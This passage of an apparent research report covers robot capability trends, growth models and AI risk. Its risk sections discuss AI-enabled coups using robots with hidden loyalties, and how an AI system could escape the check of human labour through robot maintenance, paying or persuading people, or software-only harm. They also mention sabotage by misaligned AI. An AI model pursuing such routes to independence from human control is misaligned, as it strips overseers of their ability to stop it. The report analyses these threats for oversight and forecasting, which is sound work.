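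GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 were tested on different tasks, so the drop from an hour to five minutes in four months may overstate the improvement. GEN-1's tasks included folding boxes and packing phones, while GEN-1.5's were short, simple ones such as opening a jar, and its success rate was lower. Both sets of results come only from the company. A controlled comparison exists for the effect of broad training, which is a different question. Gao and colleagues note that in the Toyota study's blind trials, broad training cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five. To measure a trend, evaluators would have to fix the tasks and the target success rate, say 80%, and report how many demonstrations each new model needs to reach it.

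The share of unfamiliar homes in which a robot succeeds is the measure closest to what a buyer wants to know, but each home counts as only one observation. With 30 homes, the margin of error on a share of 50% is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a rise from 50% to 70% would take 93 homes in each year, so a test the size of Figure's could reliably detect only a much larger rise.

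### Data, computing power and scaling laws

Developers collect data and buy computing power months before the resulting policy appears, so these inputs could give early warning. Generalist had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April it reported half a million hours, which fits that pace.

Counting robots or hours of teleoperation would have missed this growth. Generalist trained GEN-1's base model on no robot data, only on recordings from devices that people wore while they worked. *HumanScale* (2026) argues that video filmed from a person's viewpoint can be better than robot data for broad training. Gao and colleagues find that diversity matters more than volume, because extra demonstrations in a familiar place soon stop helping, while new places and objects continue to help. The number of different sites in a dataset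 is therefore probably a better indicator than its total hours.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives a formula for its scaling law, based on the amount of broad training data, D:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next action and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, each doubling of the data would cut the error by about 7%. Generalist also found in blind tests on real robots that more data raised success rates, but the formula itself predicts only the error.

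Studies disagree about how well this error predicts success. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and found that lower error went with better scores on a real robot, and *UniWAM* (2026) reports the same pattern. Cowling found nearly the opposite, perhaps partly because the first two studies changed only the amount of data, whereas Cowling compared different kinds of policy. But even within one kind, the version with the lowest error can be far from the best. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established a dependable link, so a monitor should not treat a competitor's lower error as evidence of a better robot.

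Scaling laws for success rates are more useful. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits simulated success rates with SR = a + b × log₁₀ H, where H is the number of hours of human video. From 100 to 50,000 hours, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% under familiar conditions but rose from 49.1% to 73.2% in unfamiliar scenes. Testing only familiar conditions would have missed this improvement. Success in unfamiliar scenes rose by about 9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, so reaching 90% would take nearly four million hours if the trend held. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on real robots, across 25 tasks and three robot bodies, rose as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

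Dyna's results show why a smoothly rising average gives little warning of sudden gains in particular skills. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a model trained on more than a million hours of human video, and claimed the "first true scaling law in robotics" based entirely on human data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On turning a key in a lockbox, the model scored 0% with each of the three smaller amounts of video and 90% with a million hours. If the lockbox was one of the 14 equally weighted tasks, it contributed more than 6 of the 8 percentage points gained in the last step. The figures come only from Dyna, and four data points are limited evidence for a scaling law.

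Researchers have tested computing power mainly as a predictor of a model's error. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted four curves to results from models with up to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then checked which best predicted the results of models with 4 and 8 billion. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to known results. However, the best curve predicts how accurately a model foresees the next few moments, not whether a robot completes a task. More computing power also helps only in the right combination with data. Generalist found that its models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as data grew, while larger ones kept improving. Over the range tested in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the amount of data made more difference than the size of the model.

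All these laws describe training before a robot is deployed. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they don't cover a robot that keeps learning new skills after deployment. They also don't cover frontier language models, whose skill at controlling robots jumped in September 2026 for reasons that may have had little to do with robot data.

### Prices and investment

Hardware prices and investment measure skill less directly. A cheaper robot arm lets more laboratories collect data and run trials, and makes a good policy worth using in more places, but it does not improve the policy itself. Investment pays for data, computing power and staff. Dyna raised $120 million in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Dyna Robotics closes $120M funding round to scale robotics foundation model* (2025), and announced DYNA-2 eleven months later. Funding can therefore precede a result by about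 a year, but investors also fund companies whose methods fail, and they rely on many of the same videos and company figures as everyone else.

### Forecasts that have come due

Few forecasts about robots have been precise enough to check. In October 2025, Electrek reported that Elon Musk still planned for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to work without supervision in customers' cars by the end of the year, but it still needed supervision when the year ended. Musk had also said that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026) noted that the fleet had passed that mark by 4 May 2026 with the software still supervised.

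Holson's forecast was wrong in the other direction, since robots did some of the harder household tasks much sooner than Holson expected. Holson's forecast required only one success on video, while Musk's required a car that almost never fails on any road. First successes may plausibly come sooner than experts expect and reliability later, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Roth forecasts that Tesla's fleet will reach about 48,000 miles between critical disengagements around 2031. Roth estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers at roughly that level. The forecast range of 2030 to 2033 is probably too narrow, because the 90% interval for the mileage spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, equivalent to more than six years of progress at the fitted rate. The forecast can be checked sooner, since the same trend implies about 4,000 miles by June 2027.

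## How physical capability affects economic growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expect AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Part of the disagreement is about robots. A shortage of physical labor will limit how much AI's cognitive work can add to output if robots stay clumsy, but if robots learn to build more robots, the stock of machines could multiply without more human workers.

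### Physical work as a bottleneck

Suppose a building firm gets free, instant architects, accountants and planners. It can design as many houses as it likes, but it won't finish many more of them until it finds more bricklayers. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Y is total output, C is cognitive work and P is physical work, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight a is cognitive work's share of spending today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms respond to a 10% rise in the relative price of physical work by using only about 5% less of it relative to cognitive work.

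Take an elasticity of one half and a weight of 40% for physical work. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.6/C + 0.4/P).

If physical work doesn't improve, ten times as much cognitive work raises total output 2.2 times, and a hundred times as much raises it 2.46 times. Even unlimited cognitive work cannot raise it more than 2.5 times (1/0.4). At that limit, total output grows only as fast as physical work does, so progress in robotics would determine how fast the whole economy grows.

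This limit applies to the level of output, so growth can still be fast before output reaches it. An economy that became 2.5 times as large in a decade would grow by an average of 9.6% a year before slowing down. The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Most that total output can rise |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times |
| Elasticity of 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 39 times |
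| Elasticity of 1 or more | No limit |
| Machines make half of physical work as plentiful as cognitive work | 5 times |
| Machines do the same for 90% of physical work | 25 times |
| Half of the cognitive workers move to physical jobs | 4.4 times |

The rows on partial automation apply the same elasticity to all tasks and keep the number of people in the remaining physical jobs fixed. The last row assumes that 60% of workers now do cognitive work and that workers who move into it are as productive as those already doing it.

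Price trends suggest that physical work will become scarcer than cognitive work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes, based on other industries, that the cost of robots falls 20% with each doubling of production. At that rate, production would have to rise roughly 2,900-fold for the cost of a robot to fall 13-fold.

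### What the growth models assume

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* applies the same formula to the United States. GPT-4o classed 34% of the tasks in a government database of occupations as remote work. The analysis then assumes that AI workers multiply the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced people move to other jobs. US output doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. With a 34% weight and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula above gives at most 1.5 times current output if nobody changes jobs and about 1.9 times if half of the displaced people do. So at the lower elasticity, over 40% of the gain comes from people taking up work that AI can't do.

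Epoch AI's author thinks the high elasticity is more likely, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But the people who switched were presumably those whose work could already be done remotely, so this doesn't show that additional remote work can replace physical work such as plumbing. The author also cites studies of skilled and unskilled labour, most of which put the elasticity between 1 and 3. That comparison is loose too, since surgeons and electricians are skilled but do physical work.

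*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.5, while noting that estimates fall on both sides of 1. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Faster research contributes very little to these gains. The stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% above its usual path, partly because physical tasks still hold research back and partly because ideas take decades to accumulate. The scenarios leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

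Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that machines can't do "weak links". In their January draft, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They warn that the numbers will change, because ChatGPT supplied the estimates of how many tasks past machines took over. Their forecast also builds on a history of gradual automation, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one robot could suddenly do many kinds of work.

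Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), predicts much faster growth even though its tasks also depend on each other, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. They then added obstacles, including investors who doubt that full automation is possible and workers who can't change jobs. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

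Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* presents an economic model that assumes any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation. The model contains no robots, so it cannot show how long a shortage of them would hold growth back. It also produces 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Its most useful result is that automating a minority of tasks can produce a burst of growth. In a simple formula, making the output of 30% of tasks unlimited and moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would raise total output about 2.5 times, enough for five years of growth at 20%. For such fast growth to continue after that, automation has to reach more tasks, many of them physical.

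### How quickly robots could multiply

Suppose a company owns N robots. Each does work worth v a year after paying for electricity, repairs and computing. Adding another robot costs k, which includes its share of the factory, tools and power supply as well as its body. A fraction δ of the robots wears out each year. If the company spends everything it earns on new robots, it adds (v/k)N a year and loses δN, so the fleet grows at the rate

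g = v/k − δ,

and doubles every ln 2/g years, or about 0.69/g.

In an example with invented numbers, each robot produces $60,000 a year, its full cost is $120,000, and a fifth of the fleet wears out annually. The fleet's annual growth rate, g, is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the fleet doubles every 2.3 years. If the full cost halves, the doubling time falls to about ten months. But if the company reinvests only half its earnings at the original cost, the doubling time is 14 years, because four fifths of the spending replaces worn-out robots. When reinvestment barely exceeds replacement costs, a small improvement in a robot's output can multiply the growth rate several times.

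If a new robot takes τ years to enter service, the equation becomes g = (v/k)e^(−gτ) − δ, and a six-month delay lengthens the 2.3 years to 2.9. The calculation also assumes that robots can make everything a new robot needs. If each new robot still requires a scarce part or a few days of a specialist's time, the fleet can grow only as fast as the supply of those parts or specialists.

If k leaves out the rest of the economy, the formula gives unrealistically fast growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. The formula gives a doubling time of about a month from those figures alone. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double, because robots also need steel, machine tools and power stations, which pay for themselves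 much more slowly.

Binder gets that estimate from government tables of what each US industry buys from the others. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), the technical version, finds the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up as materials and services, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that growth requires. With a single industry this becomes g = (1 − A − D)/B. This is the same as the robot formula, yearly output per unit of capital minus wear.

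Binder accounts for construction delays and poorer ores, and assumes that robots cost $30,000 each and that there is no new technology. With these assumptions, the fastest possible doubling time is 14 months if factories run at emergency intensity and nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. In this model, a robot's price matters much less than whether it can do the work. At today's factory hours, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from about 15 months to just over two years.

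Today's economy has plenty of shops and houses but few machine tools, which is far from the ideal mix for growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models the transition to that mix and finds that energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. With plausible delays and savings, energy output first doubles in four to five years and, in a typical case, doubles again 2.3 years later. The four to five years begin only when machines can replace human labour throughout the economy. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That is a fair description, because the tables don't indicate when robots will be good enough.

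Hadshar and Davidson (2025), of the research group Forethought, reached a similar figure earlier in *The Industrial Explosion*, also assuming full automation. Binder lists their work among the estimates that agree on a doubling time of about a year. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for the physical economy doubling every week.

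The yearly figure is based on the measured needs of existing factories, but nobody has built the machines that weekly doubling would require. Hadshar and Davidson use living things as a guide to how fast doubling could get. One reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest way to reproduce, so better-designed machines might be faster. Either way, comparing machines with organisms does little to show when engineers could build anything similar.

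### Objections and replies

**Dexterity that does not transfer.** Understanding AI describes the need to retrain robots for new settings as a key bottleneck. Binder replies that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate machinery too. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that hardware isn't the main obstacle. PhAIL supports this, since its remote human operator was about seven times as fast as the best policies on the same arm. Binder's claim about software is less certain, because the language models that finished tasks with floating grippers in Robots' Last Exam finished none with a robot's body.

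According to Understanding AI, conventional machines already do most of the individual factory tasks that justify a large engineering effort. Whether a task is worth automating depends on the set-up cost. If preparing a robot for a task costs $100,000 and the robot then saves $20 an hour, the task has to last 5,000 hours to break even. If preparation costs $1,000, 50 hours are enough. Generalist and Skild AI have both announced models that can learn a task from one demonstration, in Skild's case a task of up to ten minutes. If customers get the same results with high reliability, many short production runs would become worth automating.

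**Deployment is slow and expensive.** Understanding AI points out that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. If the full cost is twice the price and the robot works at a quarter of human speed, Binder's payback period rises from six weeks to 11 months. Some faults also appear only after long use. At Agility Robotics, a circuit board in the legs of some humanoids slowly bent until a cable came loose whenever the robot crouched. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. Binder may be right about the eventual outcome, but the delay could be longer, since the roboticist Rodney Brooks has rarely seen a technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployed robot in under ten years.

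**Supply chains.** *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If humanoid makers bought all the reducers now produced, they would have enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

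These constraints can loosen. Reducers can be made without clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. In their scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, and three years later factories could fairly safely be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, or 5 to 10 million if suppliers expand aggressively. Todd suggests converting car factories might allow a billion a year within five years. Denain and Rivière's figures deserve more weight for the early years because they are based on individual parts, but they leave out robots that help build robots. Even if 10 million humanoids each did the work of four people by running nonstop, they would replace only 40 million of the billions of people who do physical work.

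Computer chips may be a harder case. A commenter on Binder's technical account argued that extra spending might not speed up chipmaking enough, because the process is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. Even a small input can stop production if it has no substitute, so the objection remains unresolved.

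**Energy and raw materials.** Mining is only about 1% of US output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. But building four times today's capital would use up most oil reserves. Binder calculates that in this model, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth considerably but not stop it, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

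**Regulation.** Governments could restrict robots to protect safety or jobs. Binder expects production to move to places that allow them, where the profits and military advantages would put pressure on other countries. This is a political argument, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for or against it. A permissive country would also need chips, machine tools and advanced AI, which other countries might refuse to sell.

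**Human hands directed by AI.** If AI can tell an untrained person which pipe to cut and where, the economy may not need dexterous robots for some time. This is Forethought's first phase, and its effect on output could be large. In the example with a 40% physical weight, moving every cognitive worker into physical work would raise the limit on output from 2.5 to 6.25 times today's level. If AI guidance also doubled what each worker could do, the limit would be 12.5 times today's level. One critic thinks Hadshar and Davidson's estimate for this phase may be too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average. But the gain happens only once. After everyone has moved and learned to work with AI, further growth would again depend on machines, because workers can't be manufactured as robots can.

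The same movement of workers weakens the objection that some tasks will never be automated. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it and staff an economy 20 times as large. This assumes they can learn the remaining work, which is more plausible for sorting parts than for surgery.

### Measurements on which the two sides differ

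The cost of an hour of useful robot work combines most of these arguments in one number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot has a full cost of $100,000, lasts five years, costs $10,000 a year to run and works 6,000 hours a year. Each hour costs $5. If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, the equivalent of one human hour costs $20. If a $30-an-hour technician also has to help it for a tenth of its working time, the cost rises to $32, and hiring a person is cheaper. Halving the robot's full cost would reduce this to about $25, while doubling its speed instead would reduce it to $16. Todd projects that operating costs could eventually fall below $1 an hour for mass-produced robots that can replace human labour.

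The share of robot production done by robots is hard to define. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year, or at least 83 robots per worker per year. Automating final assembly would therefore save little labour. A useful measure would include all the human hours needed to produce each robot, including those spent making its gears, the machine tools that cut the gears and the buildings that house the tools.

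| Quantity | If physical work stays a bottleneck | If robots increasingly build robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour of useful robot work | Below wages only in a few well-controlled jobs | Below wages in more and more unrelated jobs |
| Human hours behind each new robot, including its parts | Fall slowly, as in other manufacturing | Fall quickly at every stage, including construction |
| Cost of preparing a robot for a new task | Stays high enough to rule out short jobs | Falls towards the cost of showing a person once |
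| Output of reducers, machine tools and electricity | Follows existing trends | Machine tools surge first, and electricity doubles within about five years |
| Pay for physical work | Keeps rising relative to cognitive work | Rises during the building boom, then falls as robots take over |

Pay is a poor early signal because it could rise at first under either account. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations are 34% higher in 2030 than they would have been without AI, while cognitive wages are 11.5% lower. Binder also expects factories to hire more people while they build the first robots. Pay can help distinguish between the two accounts only later, if wages for physical work fall while physical output keeps growing.

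Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, faster than Binder's automated economy grows. But Denain and Rivière note that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, and robots that do little useful work cannot earn enough to fund the production of more robots.

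## How physical capability affects AI risk

If machines could do all the work in an economy, output could grow without human workers, and whoever controlled the machines would no longer depend on those workers. This is probably the most serious way better robots could make AI more dangerous, but it would take far more physical skill than any robot has today. Robots need much less skill to injure someone by accident, to fight, or to do some kinds of laboratory work, so there is no single level of robotic ability at which AI becomes dangerous.

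The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, February 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it found that models remain limited in tasks that involve acting in the physical world or reasoning about it. Since then, language models have become much better at controlling real robot arms, though the leading ones still fail at most long physical tasks.

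### Accidents around people

A heavy or strong enough robot can hurt people nearby even if it isn't clever. Factories have traditionally kept strong robots behind fences, so this risk changes when robots become useful enough for people to work and live beside them.

The number of injuries robots cause depends on their injury rate per hour and how many hours they spend near people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 home robots each work 2,000 hours a year and cause one injury per million hours, or two injuries a year in total. If better software cuts the injury rate to a tenth and a million households then buy a robot, the total rises to 200 a year. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is no worse than one injury per ten million hours, the maker would need about 30 million hours without an injury, which is 15,000 robots working for a year.

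A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. When Berman and colleagues had language models steer a simulated robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but its score for finding a way around obstacles it couldn't see fell from 15% to 3%. The average over all the navigation tasks hardly changed, which concealed both differences.

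Slow decisions are another hazard. GPT-6 Astra took more than 18 seconds per decision in NVIDIA's pick-and-place test, long enough for a child to cross the room and reach the arm. In such cases, faster, lower-level software has to stop the arm regardless of the model's decision.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest robot model as an advance in safety as well as dexterity. This is the developer's own description, and measuring injuries per hour of work near people would test the safety claim.

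Most robot accidents would be far smaller than the disasters that AI companies plan for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous AI abilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Robot accidents could approach that scale only if many happened at once. A faulty update sent to a million identical robots might cause this, because they would all start making the same mistake.

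### Soldiers and police who cannot refuse

Rulers who want to use force against their own people need others to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and would no longer need to win supporters for a coup. Replacing soldiers and police would require machines that can do physical work, not just give advice.

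By replacing people with machines, a ruler can escape much of the check that comes from people's ability to refuse orders, even while some humans are still involved. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.6%. If machines cut the number of people to ten, that chance rises to 60%. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice people watch what others do before they refuse, and one refusal rarely stops an army.

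The physical skill that armed machines need depends on the job. Flying over a street or driving down it takes little manipulation, and machines already navigate much better than they handle objects. Holding a city for months is harder because it requires entering and searching buildings, detaining people without killing them, and refueling, loading and repairing the machines. If people do this support work, they can refuse to continue. So the risk rises first when armed machines can act reliably with few operators, and again when machines can do the support work themselves. Progress on a manipulation benchmark such as RoboColosseum could be an early sign of the second rise but not the first.

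This argument is hypothetical, and no government has yet tested it. Legislators could also require military robots to refuse unlawful orders, and the robots might do so more dependably than frightened conscripts. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of robots with a hidden loyalty to the people who built them, so a written requirement would not be enough. Physically capable robots remove the need for willing soldiers, and with it the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. Whether anything replaces that check depends on who designs and inspects the robots.

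### Laboratory work that needs trained hands

Some dangerous laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge, which limits how many people could do it. AI could weaken this limit by coaching a person or by doing the work itself, and only the second requires a robot.

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts help with laboratory work in this category. A model can reach the "Critical" level in two ways, one of which is to complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to equipment. The risk can therefore rise substantially even while people still do all the physical work in the laboratory.

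Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two levels for these weapons, but they differ in the kind of expertise the AI provides. The lower level covers AI that helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the higher level covers AI that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. A human team could do all the physical work at both levels.

Robots are some way from doing laboratory work alone, though a laboratory is a fairly easy place for them to operate. Berman and colleagues consider it already plausible to automate laboratory work with a bench-mounted robot arm controlled by a language model. A laboratory can also arrange its equipment to suit the robot, as warehouses do, so the robot may not need general dexterity.

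Long procedures are harder for robots than single steps, as the full workflows in Robots' Last Exam showed. To finish a 50-step procedure 95% of the time, a robot would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. The important change would come when robots go from usually managing a single step to rarely spoiling a long procedure, or to noticing their mistakes and starting again.

A controlled trial could show how much of the remaining obstacle is manual skill, which written exams can't. Researchers would give beginners a harmless procedure and let a randomly chosen half of them use AI. A separate trial would test whether a robot could do the procedure alone. Comparing results over several years would also require fixed definitions, and these still change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since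 the previous report.

### Dependence on human labour as a check

AI systems run on computers that people house, power, cool and repair. According to the security association ASIS, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be expensive or impossible. The difficulty of regaining control depends partly on who does the physical work. If the computers need people to keep them running, those people can stop the AI systems by refusing to work. Workers have the same power over a ruler who needs them to run the railways and power stations.

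This check takes effect fairly quickly if machines break down often. If a data centre needs one essential repair a month on average, and breakdowns come at random, the chance that it runs for three months without needing a repair is e⁻³, or about 5%. Spare equipment would let it run longer, but not indefinitely.

An AI system could escape the check only if robots made those repairs and something repaired the robots. Robots still struggle to connect cables, even in the laboratory. Keeping a data centre running would take many such skills, each performed highly reliably and with nobody available to free a stuck robot.

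| What machines can do without people | Whose physical work AI systems or rulers still need |
|---|---|
| Office work and software | Nearly everyone who builds, repairs, transports or guards things |
| Also drive, fly and patrol | The same people, except some drivers, soldiers and police |
| Also keep existing power stations and data centres running | People who make spare parts, chips and new machines |
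| Also make everything they need, from ore to chips | Nobody |

Robotaxis and delivery robots have reached part of the second row, but the check weakens long before the last row. If running a country's power stations took 1,000 people instead of 100,000, a government could choose those 1,000 for their loyalty, pay them well and guard them. Factory workforces may shrink in a similar way, since factories making humanoid robots would need few workers for the number of robots they make.

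Human labour is a real check, but a less reliable one than an off switch. A general refusal to work would hurt the people refusing as well as the system they wanted to stop, because people depend on power stations and, increasingly, on AI. They would also have to agree that something was wrong before acting together, and a persuasive AI system or a ruler who controls the news could make agreement difficult.

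### The case that dangerous AI needs no robots

An AI system could cause a catastrophe through software alone, because electricity, banking and hospitals all depend on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Yet Astra failed most of XDOF's trials on real robot arms, so for this model at least, dangerous ability in software came well before competence at handling objects.

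OpenAI also slowed its own work because of risks in software. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

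If an AI system needs something moved or built, it could pay a person to do it. People already take physical jobs from employers they have never met. It might also persuade people to help without pay, or a political leader might give it authority over them. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a route to power of this kind, in which a few officials have exclusive access to superhuman planning, persuasion and cyber abilities. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters may need only part of an army to act while the rest stands aside, so better planning or persuasion could help them while every soldier is still human.

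Capable robots could be a late warning sign of AI risk, even if they eventually contribute to it, so a government that waited for good household robots before worrying could act too late. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that automating AI research alone could speed up progress until many other threats develop very quickly. In that case, AI might learn to improve itself before solving the remaining problems in robotics. Anthropic also expects sabotage by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, to be a concern first inside AI companies, where such AI could influence later systems.

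These arguments are convincing about harm but weaker about lasting independence from people. An AI system that disabled the power grid would also cut off its own electricity. To keep running for years, it would need people or robots to repair its computers and make new chips. Without capable robots, it would have a reason to keep human society working, and people would have time to respond.

The protection this gives depends on the system's aims. It gives none against a person who uses AI to do damage, or against a system that does not care about its own survival or misjudges what it needs. It also gives little if people keep working for an AI system because it pays them, threatens them or seems to be serving them well, since such a system wouldn't need robots.

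Slow progress in robotics is therefore a poor reason to think that AI is safe. Rapid progress would still matter, because it would shorten the period in which machines are powerful but people can still stop them by refusing to work. The length of that period is one of the main things physical measurements can help estimate. The models of an automated economy suggest that the period might last some years even after software can do all remote work, since people would still have to build the factories and power stations.

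### Robotics in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that state which abilities would require stronger protections. None of the three below has a threshold for how well a model can control a robot.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security. Its examples include robotics, energy, weapons development and AI itself. The threshold concerns research on robots, not skill in using them. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds that easier to assess than ability in the other fields. A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation helped to double the pace of AI progress.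 The ability to do everything a plumber does would not be enough. Yet Berman and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic, consider even modest gains in robotic manipulation directly relevant to safety.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, is organised around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation (of people, not objects) and misalignment among the areas the framework covers. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds that Google has merged misalignment with the automation of AI research. Robotics is not one of these areas, although Google develops robot models.

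OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five "research categories", such as acting for long periods without human direction. Neither group includes robotics, and the nearest equivalent is the laboratory equipment in the Critical level for biology. In May 2026, OpenAI still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it promised a revision to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate.

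The omission matters more now that general-purpose models can control robots. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved its robotics researchers to other teams in November as these models began to control robots. New robotic skills can therefore appear in the same models that OpenAI already tests for biological and cyber risks before release.

Under OpenAI's criteria, robotics might not yet qualify for full tracking. A tracked ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, be measurable, and make possible something that tools from 2021 could not. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Ordinary accidents would not be severe enough. The loss of human labour as a check would take years, but it could meet the last criterion if people could not reverse it. Measurability is the hardest criterion for robotics to meet, since no agreed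 test shows how close robots are to running a power station or a data centre without people. However, OpenAI created its research categories partly for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously and partly for those that could undermine existing safeguards without directly causing harm, and robotics arguably fits both descriptions.

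## How a monitor could detect a rapid advance

An office monitoring robotics for a rapid advance should decide what would count as one before it sees the results, because most years include a result that looks sudden.

### What would count as a rapid advance

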